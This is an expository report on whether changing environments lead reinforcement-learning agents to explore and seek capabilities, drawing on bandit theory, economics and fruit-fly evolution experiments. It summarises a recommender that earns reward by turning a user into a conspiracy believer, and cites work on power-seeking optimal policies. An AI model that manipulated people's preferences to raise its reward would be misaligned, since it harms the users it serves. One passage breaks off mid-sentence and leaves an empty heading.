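# Does a changing environment teach agents to seek capabilities?

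## What is a changing environment, and what counts as seeking capability?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, which returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Much of the theory assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but in real settings they often change. Traffic varies with the hour, people's tastes shift, and other agents learn too.

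An agent in a changing environment can put all its effort into the task at hand, or it can use some of that effort to explore, gather information, improve its skills, or keep options and resources for later. Change can encourage this kind of investment in some environments and discourage it in others. An agent that can learn and has resources in reserve may cope better when its old habits fail, but what it learns about a changing world also goes out of date. We need a few definitions to work out which argument holds in which environments.

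### Two levers

Suppose an agent faces two levers. The steady lever pays one coin on 80% of pulls. The uncertain lever pays either on every pull or on none, with equal odds, and the agent cannot tell which by looking. A problem like this, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs, is called a bandit. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) uses an example with these numbers.

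Pulling a lever is an action, and the coin is the reward. The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. If the levers were in separate rooms, the state would include which room the agent is in. The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "try the uncertain lever once, then keep pulling whichever looks better".

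The return is the total reward a policy collects, and two settings control how much future rewards count toward it. The horizon is the number of steps that count. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ, shrinks later rewards, so a coin t steps away is worth γ^t coins now. A lifetime is the period of interaction over which the agent keeps its memory and accumulates its return. It may contain several episodes, each of which puts the agent back at a starting position without erasing its memory.

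In a stationary environment the dynamics and the reward function stay the same over time. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, lists this among the assumptions that standard algorithms need to converge on the best policy. She gives the example of a program that controls traffic lights, where the assumption fails because the flow of cars varies through the day and the same green light leads to different queues.

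### Four kinds of change

**A new task each lifetime.** Someone chooses a setting for the uncertain lever every morning and doesn't change it until night. This is the usual setup in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns within each new one. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot chef. Each kitchen keeps its pots and spices in different cupboards, so a robot trained on many kitchens can learn how to search a kitchen, but it has to find out where things are in each new one after it arrives.

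**Drift or switching within a lifetime.** Here the uncertain lever may flip while the agent is playing. Padakandla describes switching as a series of changepoints at which one set of rules replaces another. With no changepoints the environment is stationary, and at the other extreme the rules change at every step. Drift is gradual change, and it differs from switching even when the total movement is the same. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) builds on an error bound that grows with the sum of the squared changes in the quantity being tracked, so ten moves of 0.1 add 0.1 to the sum, while a single jump of 1 adds 1. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent can learn nothing from an environment that changes arbitrarily, because it gives no consistent signal.

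**The goal itself can change.** If the person the agent works for stops caring about coins, the standard of success changes. This differs from the uncertain lever ceasing to pay, which changes the facts but leaves the agent still wanting coins. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a changing goal as a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in, and the agent's actions can affect which one is current. In its example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob at first rates this at −100, but the exposure turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If the system's score is Bob's opinion at each moment, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him the theories.

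**Change that agents cause.** When several agents learn side by side, each one's behaviour is part of the others' environment. Khetarpal and colleagues show that a single learner can treat the other agents as part of a stationary environment if their policies stay fixed, but that its rewards and dynamics shift once they start to learn. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) proposes measuring how much of this "induced non-stationarity" an algorithm creates. A single agent can also cause change. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, train agents to seek out experience that is learnable but not yet learned, and those agents keep changing their own stream of data by changing their policies. A milder form occurs in almost all reinforcement learning. An agent usually estimates how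 much reward its current policy will bring, and the correct estimate changes whenever the policy improves, even if the world stays the same.

These kinds overlap. For example, Bob's change of mind is a change of goal, it happens within a lifetime, and the agent causes it. Khetarpal and colleagues deal with the overlap by asking separately which components of an environment change and whether the agent's actions influence the change.

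### Change as a hidden state

A standard trick turns a changing environment into a fixed one by treating whatever changes as a hidden part of the state. In the version of the levers where someone resets the uncertain lever at random with probability q before each pull, the lever's current setting becomes a part of the state that the agent cannot see. The rules for how that setting evolves never change. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any environment whose dynamics and rewards vary with time becomes stationary when time is added to the state and hidden from the agent. The enlarged system is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

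A new task each lifetime can be described the same way. The hidden part of the state is the task, which the environment draws once and then holds fixed. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) shows that to act optimally here, an agent needs only the visible state and a belief about which task it is in. In the lever example, that belief starts at even odds, and one pull of the uncertain lever reveals the task.

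Whether an environment "changes" depends on what the agent can see. Suppose a lamp above the uncertain lever lights up whenever pulling the lever gives a reward. The best policy is then a fixed rule, to pull the lever when the lamp is on, no matter how often the lever switches. If the lamp is covered, the environment counts as changing because the agent has to track the lever's state itself.

Whether an environment counts as changing also depends on what the agent can remember. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a program that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons, each with a fixed price pattern. A large network can learn both patterns and stop. A network too small to hold both does better by relearning each season's pattern when that season arrives, so it never stops learning, even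 though the world stays the same by any ordinary description. Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, give a simple stationary problem on which an algorithm that keeps adjusting beats every algorithm that settles on a fixed solution, and they show the same effect in computer Go.

Definitions of "stationary" differ. Liu and colleagues point out that when q is 1, two descriptions of the uncertain lever are equally correct: its setting flips at random before every pull, or it has one constant setting that pays half the time. The usual definition of a nonstationary bandit, "the reward distribution changes", therefore classifies the same lever as both stationary and nonstationary. Liu and colleagues instead propose a definition based on what the agent could experience: a bandit is stationary if the distribution of rewards depends on which options the agent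 picks and not on when it picks them. By this definition, the levers are stationary at q = 0 and q = 1 and nonstationary in between. In probability theory, a process is stationary if its statistics are the same whenever one starts observing it, and the levers meet this definition at every value of q. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) notes that this usage conflicts with the one in the bandit literature.

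In this report, an environment is nonstationary if its rewards or dynamics change over time in ways the agent does not fully observe. Tasks that change only between lifetimes are a borderline case. Khetarpal and colleagues do not regard them as truly nonstationary, because the tasks come from a fixed distribution. This report still includes such tasks because behaviour that is fixed by training and does not adapt to the agent's experience cannot suit all of them.

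The trick helps less when goals change. We can add Bob's state of mind to the state and write fixed rules for how it changes, but Carroll and colleagues stress that someone must still decide whether the earlier or the later Bob does the scoring.

### Capability-seeking and its payoff

Capability-seeking means giving up present reward to gain information, skill, options or resources that raise later reward. It takes four forms, and the levers can illustrate each:

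- Exploration is choosing an action partly for what it reveals, as when the agent pulls the uncertain lever to see what happens.
- Information gathering is spending on an observation that earns nothing by itself, such as paying a fee to read the lever's service record.
- Self-improvement is working on one's own skill, for instance practising until two pulls take the time of one.
- Keeping options and resources covers things like saving coins for the entrance fee to another room, or not locking a door behind oneself.

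The definition requires this sacrifice, so an agent that happens to learn something while doing what earns the most reward anyway is not seeking capability.

The payoff of capability-seeking is the expected return of the best policy that makes the investment, minus the expected return of the best policy that does not. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the same kind of comparison to test for the value of information, a concept in decision theory that they trace to Howard in 1966. An observation has value if the best attainable utility with it exceeds the best attainable without it. Similarly, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes a definition of the value of control as the most one should pay a hypothetical wizard to set an uncertain variable as well as possible. The payoff of capability-seeking can be negative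 because it subtracts what the agent has to give up, which both of these quantities leave out.

For the levers the arithmetic is short. Let the uncertain lever stay fixed for a lifetime of T pulls. An agent that never touches it expects 0.8 coins a pull. Trying it once costs 0.3 coins in expectation, because that pull earns 0.5 on average where the steady lever would have earned 0.8. From then on the agent knows which lever is better. Half the time it earns 1 a pull and half the time it goes back to 0.8, an average of 0.9, which is a gain of 0.1 on each of the remaining T − 1 pulls. So

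payoff = 0.1 × (T − 1) − 0.3.

This is negative for lifetimes shorter than four pulls, zero at four and positive after that. With an endless lifetime and a discount factor γ, the sum is positive when γ is above 0.75. If someone resets the lever before every pull (q = 1), the agent learns nothing from the trial about the next pull, and the payoff is −0.3 however long the agent lives. Between these extremes, the payoff depends on information durability, or how long an observation helps to predict rewards.

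An agent's payoff therefore can't be inferred from how much it explores. Liu and colleagues examine several versions of Thompson sampling that other researchers had adapted for changing bandits. Thompson sampling draws a guess from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. With q close to 1, these versions pull the uncertain lever almost half the time or more. Each of those pulls gives up 0.3 coins for knowledge that is out of date almost at once.

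### Three questions that often run together

*Does seeking capability help an agent meet its objective?* The answer depends on the environment and the objective, and one can often calculate it, as above, before training anything. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping a range of options open, which they measure with a quantity called POWER. But seeking capability does not help by definition, even when the capability consists of options or resources. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) constructs a small environment in which the action that leads to more POWER is a detour and is no more likely to be optimal than the alternative.

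Training does not reliably teach agents to explore, even when exploring would increase their total reward. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) trained agents on bandits in which the first option gives a better reward than average but is not the best available, so exploring the other options is worthwhile. Their method earned a mean total reward of 127.7 and Thompson sampling earned 123.3. RL², a standard meta-reinforcement-learning method that trains one policy on the total reward of a lifetime, earned only 56.1.

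The explanation they give is that an untrained agent cannot yet use what it discovers. Something similar would happen with the levers. An agent that tries the uncertain lever and then pulls at random averages 0.65 coins a pull, worse than the 0.8 it would get by sticking with the steady one. Training therefore teaches it to stop exploring before it has learned how to profit from exploring, and further training does not free it. Norman and Clune avoid the trap by training one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combining them only afterwards. This seems to me-

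*Does the behaviour persist outside training?*

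## When does change make information worth more, and when less?

When an agent seeks capabilities by exploring or gathering information, the benefit depends on the value of information, which is how much the agent's expected return rises when it can act on an observation. Observing is worthwhile when this gain is larger than the return it loses by making the observation.

Change affects the value of information in two opposite ways. It makes an agent's old knowledge less reliable, so a fresh look would improve its choices more. But it also makes a fresh look worth less, because what the agent learns now will be useful for a shorter time. Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, argue that business strategy researchers have mostly considered the first effect, and so have been too quick to advise firms in changing markets to explore more.

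### An illustration: two actions that swap

The numbers here are illustrative, not results from the literature. One of two actions gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. Between steps, the two rewards swap with probability c. The agent learns its total reward only at the end, so it can't use rewards to tell which action is currently better, but it can look to find out. It last looked n steps ago and has T steps left, including the current one.

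If the agent knew the arrangement k steps ago, the chance that the same action is still the good one is (1 + r^k)/2, where r = 1 − 2c. With c = 0.1, that chance is 0.9 after one step and about 0.55 after ten, when acting on the old observation is little better than guessing.

An agent that doesn't look again does best to stay with the action that was good n steps ago. It expects (1 + r^n)/2 on the present step, (1 + r^(n+1))/2 on the next, and so on. An agent that looks expects 1 now, (1 + r)/2 on the next step, and so on. Subtracting one sum from the other over T steps gives

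value of one look = (1 − r^n)/2 × (1 − r^T)/(1 − r).

The factor (1 − r^n)/2 is the probability that the agent's old knowledge is wrong, and it grows with c. The factor (1 − r^T)/(1 − r) adds up how informative a fresh observation still is at each remaining step. It equals T when nothing changes and falls to 1 when c = 0.5, because the observation then helps only on the step when the agent makes it.

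| Chance of a swap per step (c) | Looked 10 steps ago, 10 steps left | Never looked, 10 steps left | Looked 10 steps ago, 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 4.57 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 2.12 | 3.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the agent that looked ten steps ago and has ten left, the value of looking again starts at 0, peaks at about 2.17 when c is near 0.065, and then falls to 0.5 as c rises further. If looking reduces the agent's reward by 1, it is worthwhile only when c is between roughly 0.0125 and 0.25, which means between one swap every 80 steps and one every four. The old observation is still good enough if swaps are rarer than that, and a new one goes out of date too soon if they are more frequent.

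The other two columns each remove one of the effects. An agent that has never looked has no knowledge that could become outdated, so faster change only lowers the value of its first look. For an agent with one step left, faster change only raises the value of looking, because the agent won't use the observation after that step. The same increase in c can therefore make information worth more to one agent and less to another in the same environment, depending on what they already know and how many steps they have left.

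The value of information also depends on how unpredictable the change is. Above c = 0.5, a swap is more likely than not, and the agent can start to anticipate it. At c = 1, the actions swap every time, so the agent needs to look only once.

### How often to look, and how closely

The formula compares looking once with not looking at all. An agent that can look repeatedly must also choose how often, and Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, solves this problem for a setting close to the swap example. A hidden state flips at random between two values, and the agent sees neither the state nor its payoffs. It can buy information at any time for a fixed fee plus a charge that depends on how much certainty it gains. Between purchases, its belief drifts back towards the long-run average. Barilla proves that under the best policy the agent eventually either stops buying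 information for good or buys it at regular intervals, whenever its uncertainty has grown back to a set level. More volatility can make purchases more or less frequent. Barilla's doctoral thesis describes the relation as generally non-monotonic, as one would expect if staleness and expiry have opposite effects.

He also finds what he calls learning traps. An agent that starts out sufficiently uninformed may never buy any information, even though it would keep buying it forever if it had started out knowing more, with the same environment, objective and costs. In his investment example, uninformed investors hold only the safe asset, while informed ones keep their knowledge up to date and earn higher returns from risky assets. The traps disappear when the fixed fee is negligible.

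Davies (2026), in *Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition*, asks how closely to look when an observation is available at every step. The agent tracks a number θ that follows the rule

θ_t = ρθ_(t−1) + η_t,

so at each step the number keeps a fraction ρ of its previous value and receives a random shock η. The agent loses the square of its error at every step and can buy a more precise signal at a constant price per unit of precision. If ρ is low, a signal about today's value is of little help tomorrow, and the agent buys less precise signals. As ρ rises, signals stay useful for longer and it buys better ones. But a high ρ also lets old shocks linger, so the agent carries more uncertainty forward from each step to the next. Its beliefs are therefore most accurate at an intermediate ρ, about 0.8 in one of Davies's examples.

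Davies concludes that people should acquire information most intensively about things of intermediate persistence. In his equations, accuracy does peak at intermediate persistence, but the amount of information acquired does not. In the same example, the agent acquires about 0.14 units of precision per step at ρ = 0.8 and about 0.24 as ρ approaches 1, so it keeps acquiring more even where a higher ρ makes its beliefs less accurate. An agent that gives no weight to the future (a discount factor of 0) chooses the same accuracy whatever ρ is. The more weight an agent gives to the future, the more information it acquires.

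Old observations can become worthless. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) considers someone who gathers observations for a while and then makes one decision. In a changing environment, gathering for longer does not necessarily improve that decision. Some environments have a finite look-back horizon, and observations from before it add nothing.

Some variation gives an agent nothing to learn. Rasmusen (2020), in *Why Firms Reduce Business Risk Revisited*, separates uncertainty about a project's quality from noise in what a project of a given quality pays each year. In his example, a firm chooses a brand of soap to sell for three years without knowing whether it is suited to selling that brand. One brand earns 1 a year if the firm is suited and loses 1 a year if it isn't. The firm finds out in the first year and can drop the brand, so its total expected profit is 1. This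 is a simple case of option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open. Another brand has the same yearly averages, but its profits swing with market conditions, so an unsuited firm may take years to notice, and the total expected profit falls to about 0.4.

Tasks that change between lifetimes resemble the uncertainty about quality, because the agent can discover a fact that stays true for as long as it acts. The faster tasks change within a lifetime, the more the change resembles noise. At c = 0.5 in the swap example, knowing the present arrangement doesn't help predict the next one.

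### Choosing what to learn when some facts last longer

So far we have assumed that everything in the environment changes at the same rate. If some parts of the environment last longer than others, the agent has to decide what to learn as well as how much. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, introduced the term information durability for how long information stays useful. In a stationary bandit, an observation is infinitely durable. If the average payoffs reset every ten steps, an observation becomes useless at the next reset.

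Their main example is a more extreme version of the two levers. At each step an agent tosses one of two coins and wins a dollar if the coin lands heads. The agent knows that the first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second coin comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and after each step there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. One toss of the second coin shows which kind it is, but that coin will probably have been replaced by the next toss.

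The best policy here is never to explore, which earns 99 cents a step. Thompson sampling earns at most 75 cents a step on average, because nearly half the time it samples the hypothesis that the second coin always lands heads, and so tosses that coin.

The versions of Thompson sampling adapted for changing bandits have the same problem. Some use only a window of recent rewards, some give older rewards less weight, and some restart when they detect a change. Liu and colleagues point out that these adaptations improve the agent's estimate of an option's current reward but don't account for how long that information will stay useful.

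Predictive sampling, the method they propose, does take this into account. At each step, the agent draws a complete sequence of future rewards that is plausible given its beliefs. It then works out the reward it should expect from each option now if that sequence were the true one, and picks the option with the highest expected reward.

Suppose that in the imagined future the second coin lands heads on the next step. There is only a 1% chance that the current coin will still be there then, so the agent's expectation for the coin now rises only from 0.5 to 0.505. That is far below the first coin's 0.99, so the agent doesn't try the second coin. If nobody ever replaced the coin, an imagined future full of heads would imply that it always lands heads. The expectation would be 1, and the agent would try it. In that case predictive sampling does the same as Thompson sampling. Predictive sampling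 explores an option only to the extent that the option's future and present are connected.

Predictive sampling beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment that Liu and colleagues simulated. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to neural networks in *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling*. One set of networks forecasts how the rewards will look two steps ahead, and another estimates the next reward given that forecast. The method outperformed existing ones on two datasets from recommendation systems, one covering a week and the other two months. Zhu and colleagues think the existing methods explore too much because they don't prioritize lasting information.

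Lasting information is sometimes about an option that is currently useless. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, give an agent credit for what an action reveals about which options will be best in the future. In one of the two environments they compare, the environment is redrawn every round, so nothing the agent sees helps with the next round. Their method always picks the option with the better average and earns 0.35 a round, while Thompson sampling splits its choices evenly and earns 0.325.

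The other environment has six options and 100 rounds, with a single change halfway through. The sixth option is never the best one in the first half, but its average reward encodes which option will give six times as much reward as the rest after the change. Song and colleagues' method spends some early rounds on the sixth option, which lowers its reward before the change but lets it find the best option almost immediately afterwards. Thompson sampling tries only options that might currently be the best, so it doesn't choose the sixth option for the information it gives. The example is contrived, but the coming change does raise the value of exploring, because the sixth option would not be worth trying if the first half went on forever.

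When payoffs are uncorrelated from one round to the next and every option has the same average, no policy can beat choosing at random, and none of the methods did in the simulations of *Quick-Draw Bandits* (2025). But information can be useful even if it goes out of date quickly. In the same simulations, when only about the last ten rounds were still relevant to current payoffs, a method designed for changing payoffs clearly beat the others.

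### Sellers who have to track demand

A seller that doesn't know how demand depends on price has a similar problem. It learns from its sales at the price it sets, so to learn more it may have to charge a price other than the one that looks most profitable. In *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, Keller and Rady (1999) study a monopolist whose demand curve changes at random over an infinite horizon, and they find two regimes. In one, the monopolist experiments extremely and tracks demand well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly, and eventually becomes trapped using only some of its available actions.

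Which regime applies depends on the discount rate and on how often demand switches. As these vary, the best policy jumps from one regime to the other instead of changing gradually. Posen and Levinthal cite the result as a case in which more frequent switching can lead to less experimentation. Keller and Rady (1998), in *Market Experimentation in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly*, also find that two competing firms are most likely to experiment with their prices when the environment changes neither too rarely nor too often.

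The jump makes it harder to measure the effect of change by comparing one stable environment with one changing environment. Two nearly equal rates of change can fall on opposite sides of the boundary and call for very different amounts of experimentation.

The value of information also depends on the pattern of change. Keskin and Zeevi (2015), in *Chasing Demand*, study a seller whose demand changes by a limited total amount. If demand drifts smoothly, the seller gives less weight to older sales data, at a rate they derive. If it changes in bursts, the seller repeatedly tests whether a significant change has happened. Sellers can do substantially better in the bursty case because data collected between bursts stay valid until the next one, whereas under steady drift all past sales data are slightly out of date.

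### Ten options and a dispute about turbulence

Posen and Levinthal tested their argument in a simulation of 25,000 firms, each of which chooses among ten options for 500 periods. Each option has its own unknown probability of success, and these probabilities average 0.5. The chance of a shock in each period ranges from 0 to 32%, depending on the run. When a shock occurs, each option has a one-half chance of having its success probability redrawn. A firm estimates an option's success probability by averaging all its past results with that option. A parameter τ controls exploration: with τ near 0, the firm always takes the option with the highest estimate, and with a higher τ it takes the others more often.

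With no shocks, the best τ was 0.56. As shocks became more frequent, the best τ rose at first, then fell over most of the range. At the highest shock rates, the choice of τ hardly affected performance because firms could learn little whatever τ they used.

To find out why, Posen and Levinthal measured staleness and expiry separately. They froze each firm's beliefs at period 400 and checked how much accuracy those beliefs had lost by period 500. Then they compared the frozen beliefs with those of firms that had kept learning. When shocks are rare, a small increase in their frequency makes old knowledge decay much faster, while new knowledge still lasts long enough to be worth having. As shocks become more frequent, firms have less old knowledge left to lose, and what they learn no longer accumulates.

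They also found what they call an action bias, in which firms switched options more often when shocks were more frequent, even with τ held constant. Shocks make a firm's estimates more alike, and the variance across options fell by nearly a third between no shocks and a rate of 8%. A firm that sees little difference between its options spreads its choices more widely. So over much of the range, firms explored more while the best τ fell. Someone who only counted how often firms tried something new would wrongly conclude that faster change had made exploration more worthwhile.

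The best τ also rose when shocks improved the options on average. A firm then tends to credit the general improvement to the option it is already using, so it sticks with that option too long, and a higher τ compensates.

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, reran the simulation and raised two objections. First, if a firm learns by averaging all its past results, each new result counts for less than the one before. After a hundred trials, a new result has a weight of only about 1%, so the firm needs a long run of failures to notice that its favourite option has become a bad one. Second, 500 periods is too short to show how firms perform once they have settled down, so LiCalzi and Marchiori also ran the model for 5,000.

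The model lets firms discard old results. Once a firm has tried an option at least 30 times, it compares the older half of its results with the newer half. The larger the difference, the more likely the firm is to discard the older half. In a fuller version, a firm that discards results also resets its estimate to 0.5 for every option it hasn't tried since the previous time it discarded results, because neglected options may have improved.

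Over 5,000 periods, the best τ fell steadily as shocks became more frequent, across all shock rates above zero, even for firms that used the original learning rule. Over 500 periods, the pattern depended on the learning rule. The original rule gave an uneven curve, with a dip that LiCalzi and Marchiori suspect is noise. The simpler forgetting rule gave a nearly flat curve, and the fuller rule gave an overall decline.

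Forgetting also improved firms' performance. At τ = 0.5 over the long run, firms with the original rule scored about 0.2 at the lowest shock rate, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and constant success scores 1, and did no better than chance at the highest rate. Firms that could forget did significantly better whenever there were shocks, and beat chance even at the highest rate.

### Why the conclusions differ

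The disagreement is partly about whether to include the case of no shocks. LiCalzi and Marchiori call the inverse U a "visual artefact" that appears because Posen and Levinthal included this case, in which the best τ is lower than it is with rare shocks. Leaving it out makes sense if the question is how a firm in a changing market should respond when change speeds up. It makes less sense if the question is whether a changing environment rewards exploration more than a stable one, because that comparison requires the case of no change. Both papers' simulations show a similar pattern in that comparison. Going from no change to a little change favours more exploration, and further increases eventually favour less.

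The value at zero is low because each firm keeps the same τ for its whole life. In a stable world, a firm would ideally explore heavily at first and then stop. A fixed τ has to be a compromise, and the longer the firm lives, the more that compromise favours the later years, when it no longer needs to explore. LiCalzi and Marchiori's figures fit this explanation. With no shocks and the original learning rule, the best τ is 0.56 over 500 periods and 0.48 over 5,000. When there are shocks, firms need to keep exploring throughout their lives.

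The swap example shows why it matters what an agent knows at the start. For an agent that begins with no knowledge, expiry is the only effect of change. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, review models of this kind from economics and ecology. In these models, faster change generally calls for shorter searches. An unemployed worker, for example, should accept a lower wage if layoffs are common, because a good job is less worth holding out for when it won't last. For an agent that already has a working set of beliefs, a moderate amount of change makes looking more worthwhile, as in the table's first column of values.

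The learning rule matters because exploration can make up for a failure to discard old results. A firm with this fault has to collect many new results to outweigh the old ones, and a higher τ speeds this up. Some of the apparent benefit of exploring in a changing world therefore comes from correcting the fault, and an agent that forgets properly doesn't need that correction. Posen and Levinthal report that their results hold up when firms update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a Bayesian firm that assumes payoffs are fixed will still give old results too much weight, as a firm that averages its results does.

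Later work by Srikanth and Ungureanu (2025), *Organizational adaptation in dynamic environments*, separates how often a firm explores from how far it goes from what it is already doing. In their simulations, how often a firm should explore under faster change depends on how sensitive its choices are to how attractive each option looks. Regardless of that sensitivity, firms that explore should go further as change speeds up.

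In Denrell and colleagues' own model, the effect of faster change depends on how performance is measured. Many individuals each hold an option with a payoff between 0 and 1, and with probability q per period an option's payoff changes to a new random value. Anyone whose payoff is below a target tries a new option at random. If the target is a fixed number, the best target is 1/(1 + √q), which falls from 0.91 at q = 0.01 to 0.67 at q = 0.25. If the target is relative to the group's average payoff, the best target is always the average itself. If the target is a rank, the best target rises as change speeds up. The bottom 9% should search at q = 0.01, and the bottom third should at q = 0.25.

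These three rules perform equally well because, at their best settings, they all use the same cutoff. The formulas also show that the same behaviour can look like more or less exploration, depending on the measure. As q rises from 0.01 to 0.25, the average number of tries needed to find an acceptable option falls from 11 to 3, but individuals start searching much more often, so the share searching at any time rises from 9% to 33%.

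Meanwhile, agents gain less from searching as change becomes more frequent. In this model, an agent that never searched would average 0.5 at any rate of change. The best searchers average 0.91 at q = 0.01 and 0.67 at q = 0.25, so the gain from searching falls from 0.41 to 0.17 per period. With no change, the gain would approach 0.5 over a long life, and no agent would need to search again after an initial search.

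## When do evolution and training produce learners instead of fixed behaviour?

The calculations so far assume an agent that can use what it observes. Natural selection can produce such animals, and training can produce such artificial agents, but either process can instead produce fixed behaviour, which stays the same whatever the agent experiences. A changing environment has to produce learners before it can produce explorers, because an agent with fixed behaviour can't act on new information and only loses reward by exploring.

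### Which timescale has to be regular

Learning seems to require both change and stability. An animal in a world that never changed could be born with the right responses and wouldn't need to learn them, but experience would be no guide if nothing stayed the same from one moment to the next. In 1991, the ecologist David Stephens distinguished persistence between generations (how far offspring face the conditions their parents faced) from persistence within a lifetime. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning is advantageous where events change between generations but are regular within one.

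An example with invented numbers shows how the two timescales interact. An animal lives for ten steps and chooses between actions A and B at each step. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An animal with fixed behaviour always chooses A. A learner also starts with A, but then chooses whichever action was better at the previous step, which it can tell from its own reward. There is no penalty for being able to learn.

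| Good action at birth | Chance that it is still good one step later | Fixed behaviour earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A or B at random | 1 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Always A | 0.9 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| A or B at random | 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| A or B at random | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The learner gains most in the second row, the case in Bergman and Feldman's summary, where each generation meets a new arrangement that then stays put. It also gains in the third row, where every generation is born into the same world, but that world drifts away from the inherited preference during the animal's life, slowly enough that the last step predicts the next well. In the bottom two rows the learner gains nothing, whether or not the generations start out alike. So learning can be favoured by change between generations or within a lifetime, but only if the world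 is regular enough within the lifetime to learn from.

The learner and the fixed animal tie in the first row and the last two, so any disadvantage of being able to learn would favour fixed behaviour there. *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics* (Versace, 2015) reviews experiments that found such disadvantages in fruit flies. Flies bred for better learning had less competitive larvae and shorter lives.

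### Breeding flies in worlds with different patterns of change

This theory is hard to test by comparing species, because nobody knows exactly what patterns of change their ancestors lived through. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) gives this as one reason direct tests are still few. It adds that "change" often means different things in different models of the evolution of learning. With a fast-breeding species, though, experimenters can set the pattern of change themselves and see what evolves.

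Versace describes the usual method for fruit flies. Female flies first meet two smells, one (such as orange) paired with good food and the other (such as apple) with food that tastes bad. The flies then choose where to lay their eggs, and the experimenters breed the next generation only from eggs laid in the medium with the smell that was paired with good food, so flies that remember the pairing leave more descendants. When Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki did this in 2002, the share of good learners rose significantly within about 15 generations, but not in control populations.

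That experiment rewarded learning directly. Dunlap and Stephens (2009) instead varied the pattern of change in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Over 30 generations, they manipulated how fixed the best action was and how reliably a fly's experience pointed to it, according to the summary in Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009).

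Whether learning beats an inborn preference depends on both how often the same action is best and how reliably experience points to the right action. Suppose the same action is best in 90% of generations, and experience points to the right action 80% of the time. A fly born with a preference for that action is right 90% of the time, so it does better than a fly that follows its experience. If the best action is instead a coin flip from one generation to the next, the inborn preference is right only half the time, and the fly that follows its experience does better. In the experiment, too, the interaction of the two variables determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

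The thesis also reports an experiment that varied the reliability of smells and colours separately, in every combination, over 40 generations of flies. Where smells were reliable, flies evolved to learn better about smells than about colours, and where colours were reliable, the reverse happened. Dunlap told her university, UMSL (2014), that earlier explanations of such built-in readiness to learn had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". The result is a biological counterpart of information durability, because selection made flies better at learning from the source that had stayed informative, rather than simply better at learning in general.

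Some of the improvement carried over to other settings. In *Transcriptomics of learning*, Iturralde (2018) studied flies from populations that had evolved to learn better when choosing where to lay eggs, and found that they also learned better when trained with smells in a T-shaped maze. Iturralde also found signs of a trade-off between learning and the immune response, which is another possible disadvantage of learning.

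These experiments provide little evidence about exploration, however. In the egg-laying method, the experimenters give every fly its experience before the choice that counts, so a fly doesn't have to sample a poor food or lay some eggs in the wrong place to get information. The flies evolve to make better use of information they are given. Capability-seeking also requires an animal to give something up to get the information, and the flies had no opportunity to do that.

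### Foragers that pay for what they learn

Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) modelled that step in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*. An animal feeds in a patch until food becomes scarce, then spends time travelling to another. It should leave once it could do better elsewhere, and to judge when that is, it needs to know how rich the whole habitat is. In the model, the forager leaves when gathering one unit of food takes longer than a set threshold.

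A forager with fixed behaviour inherits a threshold and keeps it for a season of 4,000 time steps. A learner adjusts its threshold after every patch:

new threshold = (1 − a) × old threshold + a × time per unit of food in the last patch, travel included.

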